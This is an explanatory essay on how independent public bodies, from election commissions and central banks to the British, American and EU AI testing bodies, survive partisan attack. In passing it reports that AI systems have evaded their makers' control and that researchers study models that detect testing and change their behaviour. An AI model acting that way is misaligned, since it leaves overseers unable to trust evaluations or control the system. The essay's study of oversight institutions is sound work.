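# How independent AI oversight bodies can survive partisan attack: the record of central banks, election commissions and public watchdogs

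## What an independent public body is, and how governments and oppositions attack it

An independent public body is an organisation that carries out a task given to it by a government or legislature, through law or decree, and is meant to do so without day-to-day direction from elected politicians. Central banks are the best-known example, and others include election commissions, audit offices and many regulators. A body's mandate is its task and the powers that go with it. Since 2023 several governments have also founded AI safety institutes, which test advanced AI models and study their risks, usually without power to block a release. AI auditors do related work outside the state, examining a developer's models or safety practices and reporting on them.

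Politicians give tasks to independent bodies for several reasons. They hand over the running of elections because a governing party has a conflict of interest in a contest it is trying to win. They hand over interest rates because few people believe a government's promise to keep prices stable, since everyone knows that it gains from cheap credit before an election and that the inflation arrives later. The promise is easier to believe when the people setting rates never stand for election. Other tasks need expertise that ministers lack. Politicians also have more self-interested motives. A minister can blame the regulator for an unpopular decision, and a party that expects to lose office may want an independent body that the winners cannot control.

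The older democracies left elections to a ministry. Newer democracies, where courts and civil society were still young, set up separate election bodies, according to *Independence in Electoral Management* (Joseph 2021), a primer for the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA. Most countries now have one. Joseph counts only 17 changes of electoral management model worldwide between 2006 and 2021. The recent ones all went towards independence, and the last move from an independent body back to a government one was in the Czech Republic in 1995. Governments that dislike their election commission therefore rarely take the job back openly, but they have other ways to attack it.

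### Independence on paper and in practice

Formal independence consists of legal protections such as fixed terms, separate funding and removal protection, which means officials can be dismissed only for stated causes like neglect or misconduct. Actual independence is the degree to which a body makes its decisions without yielding to pressure from politicians or industry. Joseph calls these structural and functional independence, and warns that structural independence does not produce functional independence. If the executive chooses a body's priorities, sets its budget or recruits its staff, the legal protections may have little effect. In the extreme case, called capture, a party, a government or the regulated industry controls the body's decisions.

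An election commission can also be more independent in practice than its founding law suggests. *Democracy in danger* (Hawley and Parrett-Jung, 2025), a report for the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption, compares the laws behind five commissions. The statutes of Canada, New Zealand and Ireland declare the commission independent, while those of Australia and the United Kingdom do not. Yet V-Dem, a research project that asks country experts to rate institutions, gave Australia's commission 3.95 for autonomy in 2020 on a 0-to-4 scale, above New Zealand's 3.88 and Canada's 3.66. This comparison is limited, because one sentence in a statute is a poor test of legal protection in general.

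### Three kinds of survival

A body can survive an attack in three senses. It can continue to exist, it can continue to do its original task, and it can keep its legitimacy, which here means that people on both sides of politics still accept its findings, including the ones they dislike. It is easier than one might expect for a body to survive in one sense but not another.

The US Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces the rules on campaign money. It has a party-balanced board, meaning that the rival parties share the seats, with three Republicans and three Democrats. Four members make a quorum. In February 2025 President Trump removed a Democratic member, and at the end of April a Republican resigned. The FEC still existed, but without replacements it could no longer do most of its work. Hawley and Parrett-Jung describe how it could not fully enforce the law, issue advisory opinions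 or conduct investigations, and that was still so in September.

Hungary's National Election Commission kept ruling on complaints, but opposition voters had little reason to accept its rulings. International observers called it a "partisan committee" after the 2014 election, and after the 2018 and 2022 elections they faulted it for dismissing many complaints without sound reasoning.

A public body's work can also continue after the body is closed. In April 2025 the British government began a review of all its arm's-length bodies, with a view to closing or merging those that could not justify their existence, or moving their functions into departments. If a department takes over a body's work, that work may continue, perhaps with the same staff, but under a minister. A body can also survive but stop doing its original task, which is harder to spot. A watchdog that stops investigating powerful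 people may well get on better with them, so good relations with both parties can be a sign that this has happened.

### The means of attack

Abolition is the crudest method. The others leave an organisation standing.

- Dismissal: Trump removed Ellen Weintraub from the FEC without giving a cause, which some legal experts called illegal.
- Partisan appointments: Viktor Orbán's government changed how Hungary chooses its permanent election commissioners, and observers then judged the commission partisan.
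- Cuts to money and staff: the Trump administration froze election security work at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, an ordinary federal agency, and cut its election specialists.
- A rewritten mandate: Canada's Fair Elections Act of 2014 narrowed the election body's remit to investigate campaign irregularities, as Joseph records.
- Transfer or renaming: the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute, from here on the US AI centre, in 2025 and again in 2026.
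- Blocked publication: the same Canadian Act restricted the chief electoral officer's freedom to speak publicly about anything beyond voting procedures.
- Public denunciation: in 2020 Amanda Milling, co-chair of Britain's governing Conservative Party, joined calls to overhaul the Electoral Commission or abolish it.

Most of these methods are available only to a government or a legislative majority. Anyone can denounce an independent body, so parties out of power rely mainly on denunciation.

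Governments and oppositions also have different motives. A government attacks a body that obstructs or embarrasses it, and can make the respectable argument that voters elected the ministers, not the commissioners. An opposition's rivals may have chosen the body's members and priorities, so any ruling against the opposition can look like the government's work. A charge of bias is also easy to make and helps to explain a defeat. Old grievances play a part too. The Electoral Commission fined Leave.EU, a Brexit campaign that Arron Banks had funded, £70,000 for overspending and inaccurate returns, later reduced to £66,000 on appeal. Banks, an ally of the Reform UK leader Nigel Farage, has since told the *Financial Times* that a Reform government should scrap "virtually" all regulators, including the Commission, according to the left-wing site Left Foot Forward.

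Oppositions also defend independent bodies, often loudly, because they stand to suffer if ministers get control. Their support is tested only after political turnover, a change in which party or leader controls the government or legislature. Britain recently went through such a change.

### The UK Electoral Commission

A Labour government created the Electoral Commission under a 2000 Act to oversee elections and regulate political money. Jack Straw, the minister in charge, wanted it "as independent of the Government of the day as our constitutional arrangements allow". The Commission answers to Parliament through the Speaker's Committee, a group of MPs that examines its plans and budget and oversees the appointment of its commissioners.

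The Conservatives' relations with the UK Electoral Commission soured after it investigated the party's spending in the 2015 general election. In July 2021 the Conservative government introduced a bill that let ministers write a "strategy and policy statement" for the Commission. Michael Gove, the minister responsible, argued that the statement would set out principles and priorities for areas where the law was not explicit and the Commission had a good deal of discretion (Local Government Lawyer, *Gove dismisses concerns about threat to independence of Electoral Commission*). Other ministers said that some MPs had lost confidence in the Commission and in the existing ways of holding it to account.

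The power became law in the Elections Act 2022, which inserted new sections into *Part I The Electoral Commission* of the Act of 2000. A Statement sets out the government's priorities for elections and the Commission's role "in enabling Her Majesty's government to meet those priorities". The Commission must "have regard" to the Statement, which means it must consider the guidance but need not follow it. It must also report each year on what it has done in response. Under pressure in the House of Lords, ministers accepted some limits. A Statement cannot deal with investigations or enforcement against a particular person, and Parliament must approve it.

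That did not satisfy the critics. The Commission objected that ministers from one party could now shape how electoral law applied to themselves and their competitors. The Speaker's Committee called the Statement incompatible with the Commission's operational independence. Lord Evans, a former head of MI5 who then chaired the Committee on Standards in Public Life, compared the power to "giving a toddler a gun", which might not lead to disaster at once. Labour voted against the first Statement, which took effect on 29 February 2024, according to the UK government's *Electoral Commission strategy and policy statement* (2024). Lord Khan, who had spoken against it for Labour in the Lords, repeated the objection in July 2024, when he was a junior minister in the department that held the power.

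A year later his government decided to keep it. In *Restoring trust in our democracy*, published in July 2025, UK ministers said they were committed to the Commission's independence, but in the same document they announced that they would issue a Statement of their own. They explained that the Commission was about to receive much larger powers, including a maximum fine of £500,000, up from £20,000. Hawley and Parrett-Jung suspect the influence of a 2024 report from the think tank Policy Exchange, which recommended ministerial direction for all statutory bodies, but this is a guess. A simpler explanation is that ministers saw the power differently once they held it themselves.

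The Electoral Commission was still protesting in February 2026, when the government introduced its Representation of the People Bill, but ministers then changed their minds. On 2 March Steve Reed, the responsible minister, told MPs that the government would repeal the power "in full" (Parallel Parliament, *All 1 Steve Reed contributions to the Representation of the People Bill*, 2026). He said that MPs had raised the matter and that confidence in the Commission's operational independence was important. Reed did not mention self-interest, but it would explain the decision equally well, because whoever wins the next election would inherit the power, and a Reform government might use it with fewer scruples. *Why won't Labour give the Electoral Commission some teeth?* (Jeffrey, 2026) reports that Reform's head of policy, James Orr, called the Commission "dumb and ineffective" in undercover footage.

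The repeal, now clause 78 of the bill, is not yet law, so the power remains in force. In November 2026 Baroness Finn, a Conservative peer, gave notice that she would oppose the clause, according to Unlock Democracy's campaign letter *Electoral Commission Independence in the House of Lords*. Peers often give such notice merely to force a debate, but it is still a little odd for a member of the opposition to defend a power that Labour ministers currently hold over the Electoral Commission. *Loose ends* (Picton and Hawley, 2026) reported that the Lords were still working through the bill in committee on 26 November, and on 5 December Jeffrey was still urging the government to accept amendments.

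The Commission was never in serious danger under Labour, and its task is growing. Its acceptance is harder to judge because the measures conflict. V-Dem's experts cut their autonomy score from 3.74 in 2020 to 3.12 in 2024, about level with Ghana's commission, and the UK fell from 15th in the world to 49th. Hawley and Parrett-Jung blame the Statement, but the timing only partly fits. The steepest single-year fall in rank, from 15th to 30th, came between 2020 and 2021, before the power to issue a Statement was law, and the low point of 52nd came in 2023, before any Statement existed. The experts seem to have lowered their scores in response to the threat of one. Among the public, trust in the Commission as an independent regulator rose from 43% in 2023 to 59% in 2025, with the power in force throughout, though most voters have probably never heard of that power. A national average also doesn't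 show whether both sides share the trust, which is what matters for legitimacy.

Even after repeal, a future government could try to quiet the Commission through the Speaker's Committee, which examines its budget. Government members made up half of the committee in September 2025, by Hawley and Parrett-Jung's count, and held a majority in the 2019–20 and 2020–21 parliamentary sessions. Lord Evans has tabled an amendment to stop any one party from dominating the committee.

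### Four views of what keeps a body alive

People disagree about how to protect independent bodies from partisan attack. Some think that fixed terms, protection from removal and separate funding make an attack too slow and difficult for most governments to attempt. Others think that laws last only as long as politicians want them to, so a body survives when rival parties each expect to need it after losing power. A third group thinks that a narrow task, open methods and a reputation for competence protect a body by giving attackers little to criticize. A fourth thinks that elected leaders should control such bodies, and that shielding officials from the voters' choice provokes the attacks.

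## AI safety institutes from 2023 to 2026

Britain and the United States each founded an AI safety institute in November 2023, and within fifteen months each country had a new party in government. Neither institute was established by statute, and both sat inside a government department, so ministers could rename, redirect or close them without asking the legislature. The two were about equally vulnerable in law, but they have fared very differently.

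### Founding without a law

The British institute grew out of a meeting in Downing Street in 2023. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told the Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that AI was advancing fast enough to matter for jobs, government and national security. "The pace of development was surprising even to them," Sunak recalled in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). He announced the institute in November 2023 at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park. Its founding document is a policy paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), and no Act of Parliament followed. Now called the AI Security Institute, it still describes itself as a research organisation within that department.

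In the same month, the US Commerce Department set up its own institute at President Biden's direction, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). The department put it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which mostly works on measurement and technical standards. Leading developers agreed to share details of their models with the institute and to follow the administration's testing guidelines, but no law required them to.

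Both institutes therefore needed the goodwill of AI companies as well as politicians. An AI safety institute has to ask a company for access to its model, whereas an election commission can usually order a party to open its accounts.

### The United States after Biden

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but the institute survived. In June the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST now sets out its mandate on a page that gives it a third name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, using Trump's preferred term for AI. The mandate makes the centre industry's main point of contact in government. The centre tests models for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and looks for backdoors in adversaries' systems. It also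 guards against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, a duty closer to trade negotiation than to testing.

The centre nevertheless continued testing. Fortune (2026) reported that by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and had new agreements with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. The disputes that year were about who ran the centre and who could see its results.

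In April the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director. He had no protection against removal and was out within days, though accounts differ on how it happened. A Commerce official told Mitchell that the department had decided to go in a different direction, and her sources said it chose someone else while Burns was still joining. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House removed Burns four days into the job, partly because it disliked Anthropic, which had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology.

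Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. He resigned in July after three months, and Collins (2026), in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*, found no public explanation. Since then the head of NIST has also been acting director, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

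In June administration officials also told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented a new executive order on AI, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. Members of Congress began asking for an explanation in August, and in November the reports had still not resumed. However, the NIST page includes an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, so the pause either did not take effect immediately or did not cover reports on foreign rivals.

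The centre also had little say in the year's largest decisions. The administration put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer attributes the Anthropic decision to a struggle among people with influence over the president, including the chief of staff Susie Wiles, the Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and the former AI czar David Sacks. The centre's staff seem to have tested an Anthropic model days before it went offline, with little effect on what happened next.

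In September, after alarming reports of AI systems evading their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies to undertake "tremendous self-policing" as part of a voluntary safety pact. Biden's arrangement was also voluntary, but it gave the institute a role, since companies shared details of their models with it. The Trump administration has not said how it will monitor the new pact. In August it also finished a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models, but it had not published the framework a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

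In October the administration was planning to transfer three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a story in The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had reportedly invited those two to co-manage the centre six months earlier, which would be about when Burns lost the job. In November two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. It is unclear what "informally" meant, but their account is consistent with the earlier story.

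The American centre is very small. It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News. Transformer puts this year's funding at about $15 million, because it counts half of a $10 million loan from another federal fund, and puts British funding at almost six times that. These comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million a year, so the £360 million (about $480 million) that The New York Times gives for the British institute must cover several years. The British institute has roughly 100 staff, more than three times as many as the American centre.

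### The United Kingdom after Sunak

Labour won the July 2024 election and kept the institute. Ritchie notes in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that the party's manifesto had promised "binding regulation" of the few companies building the most powerful models. The new ministers therefore had an obvious use for people who understood those models.

In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The new name suggested a turn towards hackers and terrorists, and the institute began working with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory. But Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wrote that month that the government also had to consider risks that come "from the models themselves". In 2026 the institute's researchers were still studying whether models recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour.

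Ministers were less keen to give the institute powers. In March 2025 Feryal Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, still spoke of an ambition to legislate on the most powerful systems. Asked in July about statutory powers for the institute, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, was vaguer and said that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems. Baroness Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, gave much the same answer to a similar question in October. The institute still cannot compel a company to hand over a model or delay a release, and its researchers do not learn how companies train their models.

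It has become influential anyway, mostly because of one evaluation. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos but withheld it from the public, fearing it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The institute was the only government organisation outside the United States that could test it for safety, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. Its testers judged Mythos substantially better at cyberattacks than any model they had tested before, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). They also found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled human hacker, who would need about 20 hours.

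Security experts widely cited the findings, and the government wrote to business leaders about the danger. Liz Kendall, by then technology secretary, said many other countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the institute (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). A minister told the House of Lords in June that the institute had seen both Mythos and Fable before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

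Three months later the institute lost that access when Anthropic did not give it its next model, Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026) identified this in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* as the first such omission. A senior administration official later told Politico that the White House wanted American officials to review new models before foreign partners saw them, "because they're American companies", although the decision had at first looked like Anthropic's own. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that OpenAI had received the same request. Ruberry (2026) noted in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that some in Britain feared Washington would become the only reviewer of frontier models.

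British ministers lobbied, and on 12 October they announced that the institute was again evaluating the latest models. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that a country that depends on other people's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). The institute's worst setback thus came from a foreign government, and no British rule on appointments or funding would have prevented it.

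The UK's AI Security Institute has had an easy time at home. It now serves its third prime minister, Andy Burnham, who took office in July 2026 (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026). In October his government promised it an extra £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is about $161 million, or sixteen times the US AI centre's regular annual budget. The institute's leaders also have access to the prime minister. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, advised Keir Starmer on AI while he was prime minister, and in September 2026 the government made her vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to its AI taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). The present directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, write to Burnham directly, as in their November *Letter to Prime Minister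 Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

### The European Union's AI Office

The European Commission created the EU's version, the AI Office, in early 2024. The AI Act, which became law that summer, supplied legal powers that the British and American testers lack. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, and those with the most capable models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission, working through the Office, can demand information, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, order a company to withdraw it from the European market. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could start fining these developers in August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

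A hostile politician would need the European Parliament and the member states to repeal these provisions. The Office itself has much less protection. It belongs to the Commission's department for digital policy, its head is a Commission official, and the commissioners above it also promote Europe's AI industry. They could reassign its staff or give its work lower priority without changing the Act. The Office has faced little test of this so far, because Ursula von der Leyen, who was Commission president when it was set up, won a second term in 2024.

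### What the critics object to

Lutnick made the charge of censorship in 2025, when his department renamed the American institute. He complained of "censorship and regulations" under "the guise of national security", and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The institute had no power to limit anyone, so he seems to have been objecting to Biden's AI policy in general. Yet within about a year the same administration had barred Anthropic from supplying its latest models to any foreign national, a much heavier restriction than any the institute could have imposed. The White House seems to have wanted to control AI testing more than to end it.

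Another complaint is that the testers are too close to the companies. Both institutes recruit from the labs because few other people can do the work. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded the British institute and chairs it, was an early investor in Anthropic. He sold his stake after joining, which has cost him a great deal of money, so he is hard to fault for that investment. But the institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. In a letter published by UK Parliament, a committee also told the government it was concerned that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying job.

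In 2025, as the big AI companies were also moving into national security work, the research group AI Now objected to the British institute's defence partnership. It argued that frontier models bring their own security weaknesses into such settings.

In the United States this complaint is partly partisan. Burns's years at Anthropic counted against him because the administration was in a dispute with the company, but nobody seems to have objected when the centre signed agreements with Anthropic's competitors.

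The most common criticism is that the institutes are too weak. When staff at NIST faced layoffs in February 2025, Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, told Fortune (2025) that the savings would be "trivial" and the harm to national security "immense". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI wants the US AI centre to be able to do what the British institute does. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. This may be because its testers do good work or because companies find them easy to deal with. In October, the Federal News Network commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) called for the government to rebuild its expertise. Some members of Congress want to write the centre into law.

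British critics make the same point more politely. The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the withheld Anthropic model in the Commons, and a Cabinet Office spokesperson replied that the AI Security Institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only the week before, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Taylor's *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026) describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. The government has since said in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that it will look at how companies should report serious AI incidents and near misses, but it announced no new powers for the institute.

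People disagree most about the US AI centre's move towards the White House. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists hopes for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such jobs, and other critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others argue that closeness to Trump could bring the centre prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where decisions are made.

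That argument has some merit. The centre was far from the White House when officials ignored its work on Mythos, and the British institute has done well with a technology chief who advised the prime minister. But the British institute kept publishing, so outsiders could compare at least some of its findings with what ministers said. The American centre is moving closer to the president after its public reports stopped. Its prospects would also depend on who is in favour there. Wiles coordinated AI policy for eight months, and her departure as chief of staff was one of the upheavals behind The Information's article *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy*.

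### Existence, task and acceptance

All three bodies still exist. Survival means less for the US AI centre, because an administration that can take over a body's staff and suppress its reports has little need to abolish it. The centre still tests models, but it has largely lost the other half of its original task, which was to tell the public what the tests found. The British institute has kept doing both, except during the weeks when it could not get Anthropic's newest model. The EU's AI Office has the most secure mandate, but its power to fine is only months old.

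Acceptance is harder to judge, because few voters have heard of any of these bodies. The American centre's reports are suspended, so Democrats and Republicans have almost nothing from it to accept or reject. Britain's AI Security Institute has the support of both the Conservatives, who founded it, and Labour, who inherited it, and Davey's complaint was about a model the institute could not test. The institute is in a better position than the Electoral Commission, but the Commission has fined political campaigns, while the institute has yet to publish a finding that hurt a British party. Its best-known warning was about an American company's model.

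## The case for protection by law

People who favour legal protection see the lack of a statute as the main weakness of the British and American AI institutes, and think a law would fix much of it. The law would only need to make interference so slow and difficult that most politicians wouldn't try, or wouldn't finish in time. The best argument for this view comes from economists' work on inflation.

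### Why well-meaning governments break their promises

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, use a flood plain as one example. The government doesn't want anyone to build houses there, so it announces that it will never pay for dams. But builders know that once the houses are up, the sensible thing will be to protect them, so they build anyway and the army engineers then put up levees. Patents raise the same difficulty. Once an invention exists, the public gains most if anyone may copy it, but if the government allowed copying every time for this reason, there would soon be few new inventions.

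In both cases the government faces a commitment problem: if it does the best thing at each moment, it ends up worse off than if it had bound itself in advance. Kydland and Prescott point out that policymakers need not be "stupid or evil" to have this problem, so electing better ones won't solve it.

Inflation works like the flood plain. Firms and workers settle wages according to the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than that, labour becomes cheaper and unemployment falls for a while. Surprise inflation also shrinks what the government owes. By the estimate of Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, one extra per cent would have taken about $10 billion off the real value of American public debt in 1981. Their model reduces the problem to one line:

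loss = ½ × inflation² − b × (inflation − expected inflation)

The first term is the harm from inflation, which grows faster as inflation rises. The second is the benefit from surprise inflation. Let b be 4 and measure inflation in per cent. Once people have formed their expectations, each extra point of inflation brings a benefit of 4 and does harm roughly equal to the rate already reached, so the government stops at 4%. But people can work this out in advance, so they expect 4%. The surprise is then zero, inflation creates no extra jobs, and the loss is half of 16, or 8.

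A binding promise of zero inflation would reduce the loss to 0. An ordinary promise would not work, because once people believe it and expect zero inflation, breaking it with 4% inflation produces a net gain of 8.

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposes handing the decision to someone who dislikes inflation more than society does. A central banker who gives inflation twice the weight that society does stops at 2%. People expect 2%, and the loss by society's own measure falls to half of 4, or 2. In this simple version, an even stricter banker would do better still. But in an economy with large supply shocks, a very strict banker lets employment swing too widely, so the ideal weight on inflation is large but finite. *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* later proposed putting the strictness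 into the mandate instead of the person, by giving the bank a target below the inflation rate society wants. Under some conditions, this removes the excess inflation without the extra swings in employment.

None of this helps if the government can overrule the banker whenever it likes, but the protection need not be permanent. Rogoff argues in a 1986 conference paper, *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, that an independent bank is useful even if politicians can revoke its charter, as long as revoking it takes time. Surprise inflation benefits a government only until wages and contracts catch up, and a repeal that spends a year in committee gives people time to see the inflation coming. Kydland and Prescott had suggested a simpler arrangement without an independent bank, in which Congress would legislate rules for monetary and fiscal policy that took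 effect only after two years.

A government's concern for its reputation can do part of the same job without any law. In Barro and Gordon's model, people respond to a broken promise by expecting the worst for one period. Breaking a promise of zero inflation therefore gains the government 8 this year and loses it 8 next year, and because next year's loss counts for less, the government would break the promise. The lowest inflation it can credibly promise is about 0.2% if it gives next year nine-tenths of the weight of this year, and about 1.3% if it gives next year half the weight. A government facing a difficult election probably gives next year even less weight than that. This is one reason for giving central bankers long terms.

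### Why politicians would agree to it

The economic argument explains why a country might gain from limiting its government's discretion, but not why politicians would vote for those limits. Political scientists have two explanations.

*Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (McCubbins, Noll and colleagues, 1989) treats insulation as part of a bargain. The House, the Senate and the president would all prefer a new policy to the existing one, but each suspects the others will distort it afterwards. The president draws the most suspicion because he runs the executive branch. Detailed statutes and fixed procedures make everyone's promises credible, so the deal goes through and all sides gain.

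Moe, in *Power and Political Institutions*, finds this sort of theory too benign. People can walk away from a business deal they dislike, but those who lose a vote have to live with the result, and the winners can use public authority to build agencies stacked in their favour. According to Lewis's (2004) summary of Moe in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, a majority that fears losing the next election insulates an agency from political control so that its policy will survive the defeat. Interest groups encourage this because they value a gain less if they expect it to be short-lived.

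It is often hard to tell which account fits. In the late 1930s Senator Harry Truman wanted the Interstate Commerce Commission, an independent regulator, to oversee the nation's waterways, because "Transportation should be no political football". That sounds like a public-spirited bargain, but Lewis remarks that Truman would not have needed a commission if he had been certain that future presidents would share his views on transport.

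After a change of government, both parties have some reason to keep legal protections that they agreed on together. But a party that inherits an agency designed to frustrate it will see the agency's legal protection, perhaps correctly, as a partisan act.

### What each legal tool blocks

Datla and Revesz (2013), in *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)*, checked American agencies for seven legal marks of independence and found no mark that all the so-called independent agencies share. Even the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices the stock market, has a statute that does not explicitly protect its commissioners from removal. Datla and Revesz conclude that independence is a matter of degree, and that a president may do anything within his constitutional powers that Congress has not forbidden by statute. Judges may disagree, but anyone drafting a law for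 an AI tester would be wise to assume that presidents have this freedom.

A founding statute is the most basic legal protection. If a minister created a body by decree, a minister can usually close it the same way, but ending a body created by statute normally takes another statute. This protection is weaker where the executive has the power to abolish bodies without a new statute. For much of the period from 1945 to 1984, American presidents could send Congress a plan to reorganise or abolish agencies, and the plan took effect unless Congress acted against it in time. Congress responded by exempting some agencies. In Britain in 2010, the Public Bodies Bill would have let ministers abolish or change listed bodies and add others to the list by order. Perino (2010) argued that the threat would make every such body behave more like a government department, even if no minister ever used the power.

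Constitutional status protects a body from an ordinary majority. A majority may even want to be limited in this way. In one of Kydland and Prescott's examples, workers who control the government accept a constitution that stops them from seizing capitalists' wealth, because people then save more and wages rise. But constitutional rules are hard to change. No drafter can foresee every kind of shock, and a vague emergency clause is open to abuse, as Rogoff notes. This rigidity seems close to disqualifying for AI. A constitution might reasonably guarantee that a tester exists, but a list of dangers to test for would be out of date within a year or two. Constitutional status also does little to control who is appointed.

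Fixed terms that end in different years prevent a new government from replacing a whole board at once, but it can still gain control as terms expire. Lewis cites research on the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between unions and employers, showing that presidents took about two years on average to gain control of it through appointments. A government can also leave seats empty, which can leave a board without the quorum it needs to use its main powers, as has happened at the FEC.

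A fixed term doesn't by itself prevent dismissal. A body also needs removal protection, which in American law usually limits the grounds for dismissal to "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In *Wiener v. United States* (1958), the Supreme Court read such a protection into a statute that didn't mention removal, which Datla and Revesz think was wrong. Removal protection covers an official who publishes an unwelcome finding, but it doesn't protect the body's staff or budget. It also works only as far as judges will enforce it, and the Court returned to the subject of removal protection in 2026. Even an official who challenges a dismissal in court may be out of office for months before a ruling.

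Separate funding can limit political control over an oversight body's budget. Most American agencies send their budget requests through the White House's Office of Management and Budget, which can change them before Congress sees them. In 1996 the exempt bodies included the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors and a fund for milk marketing orders. Some other agencies had to send their requests to the budget office and Congress at the same time, so that legislators could see the original requests. Congress can still refuse the money under that arrangement. Industry fees can avoid the yearly vote as well, but then the body has to worry about the companies that pay them.

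The last tool is a duty to publish. Without one, a body inside the executive may have to keep quiet. In 1996 the budget office told officials appearing before Congress to give "frank and complete answers" but not to volunteer opinions that conflicted with the president's programme. If a body had to publish every result by a fixed date, outsiders would notice when a report was suppressed. Kydland and Prescott wanted simple rules for a similar reason, so that everyone could see when a policymaker broke one. Jamison (2026), in *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation*, recommends stronger disclosure rules to partly compensate where other safeguards weaken. A duty to publish can't stop officials from choosing harmless things to test, or from writing up the results so blandly that readers ignore them.

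### Why the next majority doesn't simply repeal it

All these tools except constitutional status share a weakness that Lewis describes. Politicians insulate an agency because they expect to lose power. If they do, the new majority can change the law and remove the insulation, so the protection seems to fail in exactly the situation it was designed for.

Defenders reply that passing a law is hard. To abolish an American agency that has a statute, its enemies must win over the committees that authorise and fund its work, majorities in both chambers and the president. They also face opposition from everyone who benefits from the agency. Rogoff makes this point about central banks. Inflation helps debtors at the expense of creditors, so some legislators will always want to stall a law that reverses the bank's decision. Rogoff also takes seriously the opposite view, that a central bank is a "mere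 veil" which the government will discard whenever the two really disagree.

Lewis thinks insulated agencies outlasted others in his data partly because legislating is difficult and partly because Congress has less reason to attack a body the president can't steer. Presidents differ sharply, while the political middle of Congress shifts slowly, so an insulated agency's policies tend to stay within what legislators will tolerate.

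The argument for legal protection is weaker in Britain, where a government with a Commons majority can pass most of what it wants. But legislation still takes time and opens ministers to challenge, as the Conservatives found when they created the power over the Electoral Commission and Labour is finding as it repeals it. A minister who wanted to replace the head of the AI Security Institute would face no comparable delay or challenge.

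Slowness can also delay changes that voters want. *Optimal Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, a law review article, responds that a moderate amount of insulation can bring policy closer to what majorities want. Elected politicians may match the typical voter on average, but any particular one will almost always be to one side of that voter, and some insulation reduces the resulting policy swings. This argument supports only moderate insulation.

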